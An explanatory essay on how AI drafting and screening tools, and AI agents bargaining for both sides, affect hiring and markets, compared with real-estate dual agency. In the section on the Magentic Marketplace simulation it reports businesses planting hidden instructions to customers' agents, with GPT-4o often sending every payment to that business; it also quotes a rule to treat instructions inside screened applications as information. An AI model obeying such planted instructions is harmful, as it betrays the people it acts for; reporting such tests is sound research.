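The main result assumes that applicants with better records are better hires on average, and that higher hidden quality never makes a hire worse. It also assumes that the ability to inflate an application adds nothing to an applicant's work and, among applicants with equally good records, is unrelated to hidden quality. Finally, it assumes that differences in this ability keep growing until any range of fixed width contains almost no applicants.

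Under these conditions, the benefit of asking for reports shrinks towards zero, and the best hiring rule eventually selects almost the same people as a rule that uses only the record. Qian and Yu prove this for all hiring rules, including those that use lotteries.

For example, suppose *c*(*u*) = *u*², so that an applicant will exaggerate by at most *θ* before the job is no longer worth it. Half the applicants are strong, with a hidden quality of 6, and half are weak, with a hidden quality of 4. The employer hires anyone whose report reaches a set level, and *θ* is spread evenly from zero to a maximum.

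| Highest *θ* | Required report | Strong who pass | Weak who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 16 | 50% | 40% |
| 200 | 106 | 50% | 49% |

The two-point difference in quality never changes, but differences in the ability to inflate eventually far outweigh it. In the last row, requiring a report is barely better than drawing lots, and applicants have to do the work of producing it.

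This happens because abilities differ, even if AI helps everyone to some extent. If every applicant had a *θ* of exactly 100, a required report of 106 would again admit all the strong applicants and none of the weak. AI also helped everyone in the earlier example of tailored letters, but the signal failed there because a letter can only be so well tailored to a job post, and strong applicants lose their lead once everyone reaches that limit. Reports in Qian and Yu's model have no upper limit, so strong applicants can always stay ahead.

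### The two-track rule

Reports can still be somewhat useful while the differences are finite. Qian and Yu propose hiring most people directly on their records, without a report. Some applicants whose records fall short can still qualify with an exceptionally high report, and the employer raises the bar for direct hiring slightly to make room for them.

In the last row of the table, the employer could require a report of 204 instead of 106. Only 1% of strong applicants would find that worthwhile, and no weak applicants would, so the second route admits very few people, all of them strong. Qian and Yu prove that under some further conditions, a rule of this kind captures nearly all the benefit that reports can still provide.

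The rule would be hard to use in practice because the employer must know the upper limit of applicants' ability to inflate, which could change with every new model. If the highest *θ* rose from 200 to 210 and the employer kept the requirement at 204, about 45% of those who passed would be weak. Applicants would also gain little, since those who qualify in the example spend at least 98% of what the job is worth to them on the report.

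The more practical advice is to stop asking for reports that don't affect the decision, but an employer that ignores applicants' costs has no reason to stop. In one of Qian and Yu's examples, the employer hires the same people it would have chosen from their records alone, while applicants spend nearly the full value of the job on their reports.

Qian and Yu assume that applicants' ability to inflate their applications is unrelated to their quality. This is plausible for surgeons, their example, since skill at polishing a resume with AI has little to do with surgery. It is less plausible for programmers who use AI in their jobs, because a polished application may be a sign of relevant skill. Qian and Yu also acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most, which would make a high report less reassuring than their model implies.

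Unequal access to AI is one reason some applicants can exaggerate more than others. Cohen and colleagues (2025) study hiring with unequal access in *Two Tickets Are Better than One*, which Qian and Yu cite. Suppose a paid model lets its users exaggerate by three points and other applicants have no help. A weak applicant who merits a 4 and pays for the model reports 7, ahead of a strong applicant who honestly reports 6. Giving everyone the paid model restores the right order, with 9 against 7, as long as the scale goes that high.

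### Who loses when employers rely on experience

Employers who trust applications less tend to rely more on experience, which hurts newcomers. Ashlagi and colleagues (2026) model an employer for whom evaluating applicants is costly. According to Qian and Yu's summary of the paper, AI makes application materials less informative, so the employer gives more weight to experience and may turn away newcomers who would have been good hires.

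Suppose a full evaluation costs an employer 100 and finding a good hire is worth 1,000. If 5% of newcomers are good, evaluating one brings in 50 on average, which is less than it costs. Before AI, a tailored letter might have raised a newcomer's chance of being good to 15%, enough to justify the evaluation. If 20% of experienced applicants are good, the employer will evaluate them even without an informative letter.

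Ashlagi and colleagues find that a fairly cheap assessment before the full evaluation can give newcomers their chance back. In the example, a test might cost 10 and pass every good newcomer and 20% of the others. The employer would fully evaluate only 24% of newcomers, so its average cost per newcomer would be 10 for the test plus 24 for full evaluations. That total of 34 is less than the 50 it gains.

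In Galdin and Silbert's sample from Freelancer.com, people who had never won a job on the site sent 13% of the applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards. More newcomers were competing just as clients began to give more weight to reputation. Visible characteristics explained very little of the estimated variation in ability, so an employer that relies on them will also miss many good freelancers.

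An additional test also burdens applicants. *Better Together* (2025) reports that requiring a 30- to 40-minute AI interview at the application stage led 75% of applicants to drop out. It also cites an experiment in which a required AI-evaluated interview reduced the share who continued by about 53%, with the best-qualified applicants and women especially likely to leave. Driving away good applicants can do an employer more harm than the better information does good. Upwork's interviews are much shorter, which may reduce this problem.

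Galdin suggests another option in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* A client can hire someone for the first tenth of a job and assess the work before offering the rest. This suits freelance projects better than permanent jobs, for which an applicant may have to quit another job.

Tests can also affect what people learn before they apply. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) models young researchers who can study their field in depth or take a shortcut, using AI to produce papers without understanding them. Suppose an academic job is worth 100 to a researcher, avoiding the extra effort of studying in depth is worth 30, and a department hires only people who have many papers and pass an interview. Those who understand the field always pass. For researchers who would have many papers either way, studying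 in depth is worthwhile only if at least 30% of those who take the shortcut fail the interview. If the department values papers enough to hire on them alone, nobody in the model has a reason to study in depth.

### What a shared provider adds

Most of this loss of information would happen even without a shared provider. ChatGPT can tailor a letter for an applicant when the employer uses no AI. Freelancer.com serves both sides, but in these years it ranked applications mainly by freelancers' reputation and past work and ignored the text of their proposals. Self-preference in the ranking therefore can't explain why proposals lost value.

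Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored three points higher had a 30% to 40% better chance of success. That advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after Freelancer.com launched its own tool, which suggests that both outside tools and the platform's own contributed to the decline. An independent company could have offered a similar tool, but Freelancer.com could build its tool into the application page, where it read the job post automatically and wrote a letter with one click. Freelancers used it for 17% of all the letters they sent after the launch, and submitted more than three quarters of those letters within a minute of clicking the button.

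A shared provider can also make access more or less equal. Freelancer.com limited its tool to members on plans that cost at least $8.95 a month. Giving it to everyone would have removed one reason some applicants could inflate their applications more than others, but it would also have made more letters equally tailored.

If the provider also drafts job posts, both the posts and the applications can become less informative. A letter tailored to a generic post can do little more than repeat it, so a close match in wording is weak evidence that the applicant understands the job.

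The provider also has information that could replace part of the lost signal. Freelancer.com knew which letters its tool had written and how long each freelancer had spent on an application, but clients saw neither. In Galdin and Silbert's data, time spent still predicted a five-star result after March 2024, but proposal quality no longer did. A platform could show clients the time spent, but freelancers could then inflate it by leaving the page open.

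## Whose interests the shared provider serves

A platform that knows how long an applicant spent on a letter, or which tool wrote it, has to decide whether to tell evaluators. That decision depends partly on where its money comes from. A shared provider can sell subscriptions to applicants, sell them to evaluators, or take a fee when the two make a deal, and Upwork does all three.

Freelancers on Upwork's free plan can send Uma about ten messages a week, and Upwork alerts them when they have used half. Those who pay for Freelancer Plus get full access. According to Bottoms, the paid plan also shows freelancers how their proposals compare with others and tells them about new jobs as they appear, so they can apply faster. Clients on the paid Business Plus plan were the first to get AI-made shortlists. Upwork also takes a percentage of what clients pay freelancers through the site.

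### What each kind of payment rewards

The provider earns subscription fees from applicants for as long as they keep applying, and those who find steady work may cancel. Applicants renew if they believe the help improves their chances, but they can rarely check this because they don't know how they would have done without it. Showing subscribers how they compare with competitors gives them useful information, but it also helps sell subscriptions, since each subscriber who improves makes the others look worse.

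Evaluators' subscriptions give the provider a more direct incentive to be accurate, but only in ways evaluators can observe. An employer sees how the people it hired perform but almost never learns how those it rejected would have performed. It may therefore renew a tool that saves a day of reading even if the tool regularly passes over the best candidate. Screening tools are also worth more when there are more applications to screen, and cheap drafting help increases the number of applications.

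A fee per match rewards closing deals, as an estate agent's commission does. With a fee of 10%, a job that pays 1,000 brings the provider 100 whether the client hires the best applicant or the fifth best. Suppose more careful screening would cost the provider 30 and make the work worth 200 more to the client. The fee stays at 100, so the provider has no immediate reason to spend the 30. It may have a reason if satisfied clients come back. If careful screening raises the chance of a second job of the same size from 40% to 80%, it earns the provider another 40 on average, which is more than the 30 it cost.

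### The same ranking at a higher price

Suppose 100 applicants compete for ten jobs at one employer, and a provider sells each of them the same help for $20. The help adds one point to every application's score, so the ranking doesn't change. The employer hires the same ten people, and the applicants as a group are $2,000 worse off.

Each applicant has good reason to buy the help. Suppose a job is worth 1,000 to each applicant and the help costs 20. Nobody knows their own rank, so each expects a 10% chance of getting the job. An applicant who was the only one to buy the help would move up five places, raising that chance to 15%, a gain worth 50. An applicant who was the only one to refuse it would drop five places and have a 5% chance, losing 50 to save 20. But when everyone buys it, their chances stay at 10%, and each is 20 worse off than if the help had not existed.

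The employer has always read in full every application that scores at least 7. There used to be 20 of these, and reading each one costs 10 in staff time. With the extra point, 60 applications pass. The provider now offers the employer a better screening tool, at a price of 300, that picks out the original 20.

| | No help | Applicants buy help | Employer buys screening too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants spend | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
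| Employer spends on reading | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| Employer spends on screening | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Provider earns | 0 | 2,000 | 2,300 |

The employer is right to buy the tool, since 500 is less than 600, but it spent only 200 before. The provider has earned 2,300, and the same ten people have the jobs. Nobody at the provider needs to have planned this, since two product teams that each sell what their own customers want would produce the same result without coordinating.

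An employer who knew that every score had risen by exactly one point could raise its cut-off to 8 and save the 300. Employers usually don't know how much help applicants had. The provider has a much better idea, but it would lose a sale by telling employers.

The example no longer applies if the help improves matches. If clearer letters meant that just one of the ten jobs went to someone whose work was worth 3,000 more to the employer, the gain would exceed everything the provider charged. Some help probably does improve matches, such as the spelling and grammar corrections that made jobseekers' resumes clearer. Freelancer.com's one-click letters seem closer to the example, or worse than it.

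The arrangement can also fail if evaluators switch to a company that sells only screening. Such a company has no drafting revenue to protect, so it can tell employers how little a polished letter means, or replace the letter with a supervised test. This threat is stronger for screening software than for a marketplace, because an employer that leaves Upwork also loses access to its freelancers and their work histories. Switching providers also doesn't stop applicants from using ChatGPT. Competition among drafting tools helps applicants more, because a free chatbot makes it hard to charge $20 for the same letter.

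Not all of Upwork's choices fit the example. Replacing cover letters with interviews reduces the need for drafting help, which might persuade a freelancer to subscribe, and offering shortlists on the Basic plan gives clients one less reason to upgrade. A platform that earns money from completed jobs has some reason to give up subscription revenue if better evidence leads to more hiring.

### One agent with several principals

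Economists call it common agency when several principals try to influence the same agent. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) presents a general model of it, with examples that include brokers in travel, insurance and real estate. The paper also mentions that many manufacturers' agents, who sell goods for several firms, refuse to represent two firms whose products compete directly.

In the model, each principal promises the agent payments that depend on the results, at the same time as the others and without consulting them. The principals see the results but not what the agent does. Only the total payment matters to the agent. Suppose a provider can tune its ranking to reward either polish or accuracy. If applicants as a group would pay 2,000 more for polish and employers would pay 2,500 more for accuracy, the provider chooses accuracy.

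Bernheim and Whinston prove that principals who share an agent sometimes do as well separately as they would united. If a united group could get the action it would choose when watching the agent without having to watch, and at no extra cost, separate principals can get that action too. But if hidden effort makes even a united group settle for a worse action, acting separately generally leads to one that is worse still.

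Free-riding can lead a shared provider to take less care than its customers would jointly want. Suppose ten employers use the same screening provider, and more careful checks would be worth 50 to each of them but would require 300 in extra payments. The checks would be worth 500 to the employers together, so they should pay. In the model, however, an employer acting alone weighs its own gain of 50 against the whole 300 and declines.

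The theory is less reassuring for applicants than for employers. A principal has influence because its payment changes with the result, but a job seeker on a monthly plan pays the same whether or not the ranking is fair. A large employer can negotiate terms or threaten to leave. Even when the outcome is efficient, the model puts almost no limits on how the gains are divided among the principals. It also includes only principals' gains, which excludes applicants who buy nothing.

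Bernheim and Whinston suggest that the principals pay an intermediary, and that only the intermediary deals with the agent. A research conference that arranges AI feedback for its authors and also sets the rules for its reviewers comes close to this. But the remedy works only if the principals can't approach the agent directly, and authors can always buy more feedback elsewhere.

### What reputation can protect

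A provider that expects to be in business for years may prefer accurate evaluation even when less accurate evaluation would earn more this month. Employers who keep making bad hires will cancel, and applicants have little use for a platform that good employers have left. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, applies similar reasoning to honesty. It says that Claude is in "an unusually repeated game" because it talks with so many people, so even a lie that seems justified in one conversation can damage trust in all the others.

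The argument that reputation gives a provider reason to serve people well is a good one wherever customers can see what went wrong. Employers notice a weak hire, so a provider has reason to avoid recommending one. But they don't notice a strong newcomer whom the screening model ranked 40th, and the newcomer sees only a rejection, which has many possible causes. Reputation therefore protects employers better than applicants, and guards against bad hires better than unfair rejections. Credit rating agencies, which collect fees from the companies they rate, have long relied on the same argument.

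### What developers tell their models

The company that makes a model can also train it to respect the people on both sides. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses the word "principals" for those Claude acts on behalf of: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Claude doesn't act on behalf of other people in a conversation, but it should still consider their interests.

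Anthropic says that when Claude negotiates for someone, even with another copy of Claude, it should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. It should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, though it may keep information to itself. An assistant negotiating for a freelancer could decline to reveal the lowest rate the freelancer would accept, but it could not invent a competing offer. When Claude screens applications, it should treat any instructions inside them as information, not commands, so it should not obey a hidden line asking for top marks.

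These duties depend on a person's role in a given conversation. One copy of Claude can draft a freelancer's letter while another rates it for the client, and both can follow the rules. If one platform built both tools, it would be the operator in both conversations. When an operator's goals conflict with a user's, Anthropic wants Claude to lean towards the operator, unless this would mean, for example, actively harming users or deceiving them in ways that damage their interests. The platform could probably have its assistant recommend a paid plan, but it could not have the assistant falsely tell freelancers that clients never read letters written on the free plan.

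Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says some specialised models don't fully fit it. It also acknowledges that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as intended.

OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that another value, care, includes attention to the circumstances of "those affected". In hiring, that would cover the applicant whom an employer's model is judging. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar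 to the old one in philosophy and practice. He criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which gives a model little guidance in difficult cases.

*Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's commitments to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, and never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The commitment on hidden instructions doesn't bind a hiring platform that builds on OpenAI's models. The commitment to benefit the user doesn't settle a conflict between two users, because OpenAI could keep it both by helping an applicant write a letter that oversells them and by helping the employer see through that letter.

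### Models that bargain for both sides

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used AI models to represent both buyers and sellers in a real market. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees, each with a $100 budget, told Claude in interviews of less than ten minutes what they would sell or buy and at what price. Their Claude agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's Slack without consulting the employees again.

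The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The employees exchanged goods for only one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all 782 deals in the four runs, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, on an average price of about $20. One seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

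The participants hardly noticed the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. This weakens the argument from reputation, because customers can't punish a provider for a disadvantage they don't notice.

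The estimates also resemble the example with 100 applicants, because the two sides' upgrades nearly cancel out. If both sides upgrade from Haiku to Opus, the seller's model raises the price by $2.68 and the buyer's lowers it by $2.45, for a net increase of 23 cents. Each side would have paid for the better model mainly to keep up with the other, and one company would have sold both upgrades. The upgrades could still have been worthwhile overall if they had led to more deals, but the all-Opus run that counted produced slightly fewer deals than the four-run average of about 196.

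Instructions made much less difference. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. After adjusting for those, Anthropic found no significant effect, and buyers who had asked for it didn't pay less. Anthropic notes that other researchers have found prompting matters. The participants were 69 volunteers from one company trading with their colleagues, so this result may not hold in a tougher market.

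Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested more models in a simulated market, mostly at Microsoft. Assistant agents acted for customers who wanted a meal or a contractor, and service agents acted for competing businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers scored each purchase as

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is what a fully suitable purchase is worth to the customer, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set *V* at twice the average price of the items. A customer whose meal normally costs $15 therefore gains $18 by getting it for $12, but loses the whole $12 if the restaurant lacks the parking they asked for.

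When the researchers gave the assistants the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. With an ordinary search, going from three results to 100 cut customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The assistants also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. Even at its most balanced, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. If a client's hiring agent behaved like this, a freelancer would gain more from applying early than from submitting a stronger application, and the faster job alerts in a plan like Freelancer Plus would be worth paying for regardless of the freelancer's ability. Uma compares candidates side by side, so it may not have this weakness, and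 newer models may have less of it.

Some businesses in the simulation used fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o often sent every payment to the business with the hidden instructions, while GPT-4.1, from the same developer, mostly resisted. Who made a model is therefore of little use in predicting how well it will protect its user. Bansal and colleagues attribute customers' losses to agents' mistakes, not to conflicting incentives, which the simulation didn't include.

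Neither experiment shows whether it matters that both agents come from the same developer. Every agent in Project Deal was Claude, and Bansal and colleagues didn't compare same-developer pairs with mixed ones. One exchange in Project Deal suggests it's worth testing. A buyer's agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself, mentioning that it was Claude, and the seller's agent welcomed the sale to "a fellow Claude". A proper test would use equally strong models, give each side a secret price limit, and compare the prices that same-developer and mixed pairs agree on.

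## Real estate agents who act for both buyer and seller

Researchers have studied people who bargain for both sides, mostly in American home sales, for much longer than they have studied AI agents. A seller in the United States usually signs a contract with a brokerage, and one of its agents advertises the home in a multiple listing service, a database that local brokerages share. If another agent brings the buyer, the two agents split the commission. In dual agency, the same agent or brokerage represents the buyer and the seller.

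### From subagents to dual agents

For decades, the agent who showed homes to a buyer usually worked for the seller. The National Association of Realtors, the agents' main trade association, defined a listing service as a way for each member to offer "subagency" to all the others. A subagent who found a buyer earned part of the commission and owed loyalty to the seller.

Many buyers misunderstood whom their agent represented. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff surveyed buyers and sellers across the country for *The Residential Real Estate Brokerage Industry* (1983). In sales with two brokers, nearly three quarters of the buyers and sellers believed that the second broker represented the buyer. According to a later staff letter, FTC (1990), nearly three quarters of buyers had told their agent the most they would pay, and more than four fifths of those expected the agent to keep it secret.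 About 60% of buyers had therefore confided their price limit to someone who may have had a duty to tell the seller. An employer who learns an applicant's lowest acceptable salary has the same advantage as a seller who learns a buyer's price limit.

According to the real estate news service Inman (2011), many listing services used to pay the broker who brought the buyer only for acting as the seller's subagent. This changed in 1993, when the National Association of Realtors revised its model rules. More buyers then hired their own agents, but a brokerage could now owe loyalty to both the buyer and the seller in the same sale. Most states allowed this if the brokerage disclosed it and both clients consented.

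Subagency still exists. The Consumer Federation of America (2019), an association of consumer groups, warned that buyers still revealed their price limits to subagents. Since 1 January 2026, Texas has required a written agreement before an agent advises a residential buyer. The Texas Real Estate Commission says that without one, an agent can show the home and state its size, price and terms, but can't offer an opinion on it.

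### What a dual agent may do

A dual agent must keep each client's bargaining position secret but disclose important facts about the property. In California, for example, an agent who knows that the cellar floods must tell the buyer, but must not reveal that the seller would take $20,000 less. Alabama requires both clients to give informed written consent before an agent acts for both.

Dual agents also withhold much of the advice that people hire an agent for. Hawaii Living's *‘Dual Agency’*, a brokerage's guide, explains that a dual agent can't recommend what the buyer should offer or what the seller should accept. When New York considered banning dual agency in 1990, the FTC staff defended a limited version in which the agent is a "messenger of positions", arguing that some people want only this service and could get it for less than two full agents would cost. But the price doesn't always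 fall, because a dual agent may collect the whole commission of 5% or 6%, as the Consumer Federation of America noted.

Keeping both halves of the commission gives agents a strong reason to prefer their own buyers. Suppose the commission is 5%, the agent's own client offers $400,000 for a home, and a buyer with another agent offers $410,000. The agent's side earns the full $20,000 commission from the first offer, but only half of the $20,500 commission, or $10,250, from the second. If the seller takes the lower offer, the agent's side earns $9,750 more and the seller receives $9,500 less after commission. The outside buyer would have to offer $800,000 for the agent's side to earn as much from either sale.

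Forbidding advice on price doesn't remove this incentive, because an agent can also favour their own buyer by delaying the public listing. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) warned that such practices can lead clients to sell later or for less.

### Two agents from one brokerage

A brokerage can also assign one of its agents to the buyer and another to the seller, an arrangement called designated agency. Each client then has someone who can advise them on price. The two agents still share an employer or supervising broker, and may share information. *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate a Cause for Concern?* (Kadiyali, Prince and Simon, 2014) mentions regular meetings where a brokerage's agents describe their listings and what their buyers are looking for.

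A brokerage that represents both buyer and seller can match them well, but its agents may also have a financial incentive to promote its own listings. About 20% of home sales in North America take place within one brokerage, according to *Understanding In-House Transactions in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry* (Han and Hong, 2015). Han and Hong found that agents promote their brokerage's listings more when they earn more by doing so, and less when clients know about the incentive. Using a model, they estimate that this promotion accounts for about a third of in-house sales.

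State laws on dual agency differ. Luxury Presence's *What Is Dual Agency in Real Estate?* and Clever's *Everything you need to know about dual agency*, two guides from companies that serve the industry, each list eight states that ban or restrict it. Both include Alaska, Colorado, Florida, Kansas, Texas, Vermont and Wyoming, but the first adds Maryland and the second Oklahoma. The National Association of Realtors' *Real Estate Agency Annual Report Executive Summary* (2019) counted only four states that prohibit it.

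The counts depend partly on how people define dual agency. Maryland bars one person from representing both sides but lets a brokerage assign an agent to each. Texas law calls a brokerage with clients on both sides an "intermediary" and lets it appoint separate agents to advise them. Florida forbids dual agency even with disclosure and presumes that an agent is a transaction broker, who helps with the sale without being fully loyal to either side. Even where dual agency is illegal, a brokerage can earn both halves of the commission under one of these other names (Inman, 2011).

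In California, the buyer's agent and the seller's agent can have the same duties. In *Horiike v. Coldwell Banker Residential Brokerage Co.* (2016), the buyer and seller of a luxury home had different agents at Coldwell Banker, and both parties had agreed that the brokerage would act for them. After the sale, the buyer, Hiroshi Horiike, discovered that the marketing materials had given a much larger floor area than the building permit. He sued the brokerage and the seller's agent.

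The trial court dismissed the claim that the seller's agent had breached a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to put a client's interests first. It reasoned that this agent had represented only the seller. The California Supreme Court disagreed, because the brokerage owed Horiike a fiduciary duty as his agent, and under California law an individual agent who acts for a brokerage in a sale owes the same duty. The seller's agent therefore had to find out about facts that affected the home's value, including the discrepancy, and tell Horiike. The court didn't decide whether the agent had breached this duty, and its ruling didn't require the agent to reveal the lowest price the seller would accept, which California law keeps confidential.

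An AI company that assigns its drafting tool to one team and its screening tool to another resembles a brokerage that designates separate agents for the buyer and the seller. The reasoning in *Horiike* would apply only if the company owed both customers a similar duty, and an ordinary software subscription may not create one.

### What happens to prices

Studies of dual agency typically use each home's size, age, location and other characteristics to predict its sale price. They then test whether dual-agency homes sold for more or less than predicted.

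| Study | Sales | Price in dual agency | Time to sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardiner and colleagues | Hawaii, about 2,000 before a 1984 disclosure law | 8.0% lower | 8.5% shorter |
| The same study | Hawaii, about 2,000 after the law | 1.4% lower | 8.1% shorter |
| Kadiyali and colleagues | Long Island, 10,888 in 2004–2007 | No overall difference | Unclear |
| Johnson and colleagues | Sales grouped by type of owner | No average difference, but large gaps for some owners | Not compared here |
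| Zillow | United States, about 6.8 million in 2023–2025 | About $2,165 lower | Not reported |

Gardiner, Heisler and colleagues (2007), in *The Impact of Dual Agency*, found the largest average discount. A law then required agents to tell both parties in writing that one firm represented them, and the discount was much smaller afterwards. Disclosure may have helped, but the housing market also had years to change between the two sets of sales, which date from 1977–1980 and 1987–1989, according to *The Cost Of Dual Agency In Real Estate Transactions*.

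On Long Island, dual agency had no overall effect because two opposing effects offset each other. A working-paper version, *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate Transactions a Cause for Concern?*, found higher asking and sale prices in very fast dual-agency sales. The researchers suspected that agents with a buyer already in mind had encouraged sellers to ask for more. In other sales, agents seemed to press sellers to accept less. It made little difference whether one person or two colleagues handled the sale, which suggests that designated agents don't remove the problem. Even so, the researchers doubted that banning dual agency would make people much better off.

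Johnson, Lin and Xie (2015), in *Dual Agent Distortions in Real Estate Transactions*, also found no average effect of dual agency on price, but they did find differences when they separated the homes by owner. Dual agency was associated with prices 6.35% higher for homes owned by agents, 5.14% lower for those owned by banks and 25.10% lower for those owned by the government. An agent who owns the home gains directly from a high price, while a bank or government department may watch the sale less closely than a family would. The discounts could also reflect poor condition, if buyers of neglected homes often used the listing agent and the records didn't show the neglect. In an earlier working paper using Indiana data, Xie found faster sales under dual agency and no effect on price.

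The largest and newest estimate comes from *Selling with one agent on both sides cost home sellers $1.49 billion* (2026), by the property website Zillow. Zillow compared each sale price with its own estimate of the home's value three months earlier, adjusted for local price changes. It counted only sales in which one person represented both sides, which were 4.7% of the sample. The dual-agency loss was $2,165, or about 0.7% of a typical price of about $325,000. That price is implied by Zillow's finding that homes sold outside the listing services typically lost 1.3%, or $4,230.

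The total of $1.49 billion is less reliable. Dividing it by $2,165 gives about 690,000 sales, but 4.7% of 6.8 million is only about 320,000. Zillow seems to have applied its results to all the sales it began with, more than 15 million, including those that didn't meet its standards for the analysis. Garza (2026) reports in *Zillow Claims Off-Market Sellers Lost Over $1.3 Billion* that Paul Carrillo, an economist at George Washington University, found the direction of Zillow's results unsurprising but was wary of the billion-dollar figures. Zillow also has a commercial interest in public listings.

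### Why the estimates differ

Studies differ in which sales they count as dual agency. Gardiner and colleagues count sales where one firm handles both sides, while Zillow counts only those where one person does. Kadiyali and colleagues acknowledge that dual agency's share of their Long Island sales may seem high. They think some of these sales were really subagency, but the listing records don't show whom the second agent represented. Subagency tends to raise prices, so including these sales could hide a discount from dual agency.

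Homes also don't end up with a dual agent at random. Suppose neglected homes sell for 5% less than other homes with the same recorded features, whoever handles the sale. If they make up 30% of dual-agency sales and 10% of others, dual agency will appear to lower prices by about 1% (1.5% minus 0.5%), even if the agents do nothing wrong. That is close to Gardiner and colleagues' estimate for the years after the law. The bias can run the other way if agents keep the most attractive homes for their own buyers.

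*Dual Agency Representation* (Brastow and Waller, 2013) found that dual-agency sales are more common near the beginning or end of the seller's contract with the agent. Early on, the agent may already know a suitable buyer, which saves everyone time. Near the end, the agent has more reason to push for a deal because they may lose the whole commission if the home doesn't sell. Brastow and Waller concluded that both efficiency and conflicting incentives play a part. *Determinants of dual agency transactions* (Waller and Li, 2026) adds that commission splits, pricing, contract length and search costs influence which homes agents sell in-house. A study that doesn't account for these differences will attribute some of their effects to dual agency.

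### AI assistants for agents in China

*AI Copilots in Real Estate* (Cong, Hui and Zhou, 2025) studies what happens when agents on both sides get help from AI. China's largest platform for resale homes introduced the AI assistant on 16 January 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT. The assistant used transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) and other deep-learning models, but it was not an open-ended chatbot.

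Large Chinese brokerages often act for both sides of a sale. The AI system suggested homes and replies in agents' chats with buyers, and price changes and listing titles and descriptions in their chats with sellers. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions, and by the end of 2019 they followed about 60% of them.

In the city of Jinan, the company kept the assistant on in 34 neighbourhoods chosen at random and blocked it in 34 others for about 11 months. In the blocked neighbourhoods, 52.7% of homes sold within three months, and the share was about 11 percentage points higher where agents had the assistant. With the assistant, sellers waited 31% less time and buyers 36% less, and prices were 4.8% higher. Agents who lost the assistant saw a message in their app that it was under maintenance, and their frustration may account for some of the difference.

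To separate the two sides, the researchers used about 232,000 sales from 18 other cities in 2018 and 2019. The assistant worked only in the platform's app, so it reached more people in districts where more clients already used the app. The researchers measured this share separately for buyers and sellers and estimated

outcome = *β*₁ × (after × buyers' share) + *β*₂ × (after × sellers' share) + controls

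where "after" is 1 once agents had the assistant and 0 before. The table shows the estimated effects of a share 10 percentage points higher on each side.

| Outcome | Buyers' share 10 points higher | Sellers' share 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Sold within three months | +1.7 points | +4.1 points |
| Seller's time to sale | −2.3% | −4.8% |
| Buyer's time to purchase | −1.4% | −2.5% |
| Price | +1.2% | 0.0% |
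| Buyer's rating of the agent (out of 5) | +0.013 | +0.015 |
| Seller's rating of the agent (out of 5) | +0.029 | +0.014 |

Help on either side saved time for both buyers and sellers. Help on the sellers' side shortened sellers' wait by 4.8%, and help on the buyers' side shortened it by 2.3%. Buyers saved more time from help on the sellers' side (2.5%) than from help on their own (1.4%), perhaps because better prices and descriptions led to fewer wasted negotiations.

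The effect on price is more troubling for buyers. The 1.2% increase adds about 28,000 yuan ($4,000) to an average home of about 2.4 million yuan. It came from the tools for the buyers' side, while the sellers' tools had practically no effect. Buyers may have found better homes and willingly paid more for them. Consistent with this, districts with more buyers on the app had fewer viewings after the launch, and more buyers there praised their agent's recommendations. But an assistant that writes an agent's replies could also make the agent more persuasive. Cong and colleagues favour better matching as the explanation, though they acknowledge that their data can't separate it from persuasion or bargaining.

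Higher ratings don't prove that people were served better, since participants in Anthropic's market barely noticed when a weaker model cost them money. The study also didn't compare sales where one brokerage represented both sides with sales where each side had its own, so it measures the effects of helping each side but not the effects of a conflict of interest.

### A price to divide and a verdict to get right

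As with a salary, any home price between the least the seller will accept and the most the buyer will pay leaves both better off than no deal. If a dual agent moves the price from $400,000 to $390,000, the buyer gains the $10,000 that the seller loses. No single price in the range is the correct one, so an agent can be reasonably neutral by relaying offers without comment.

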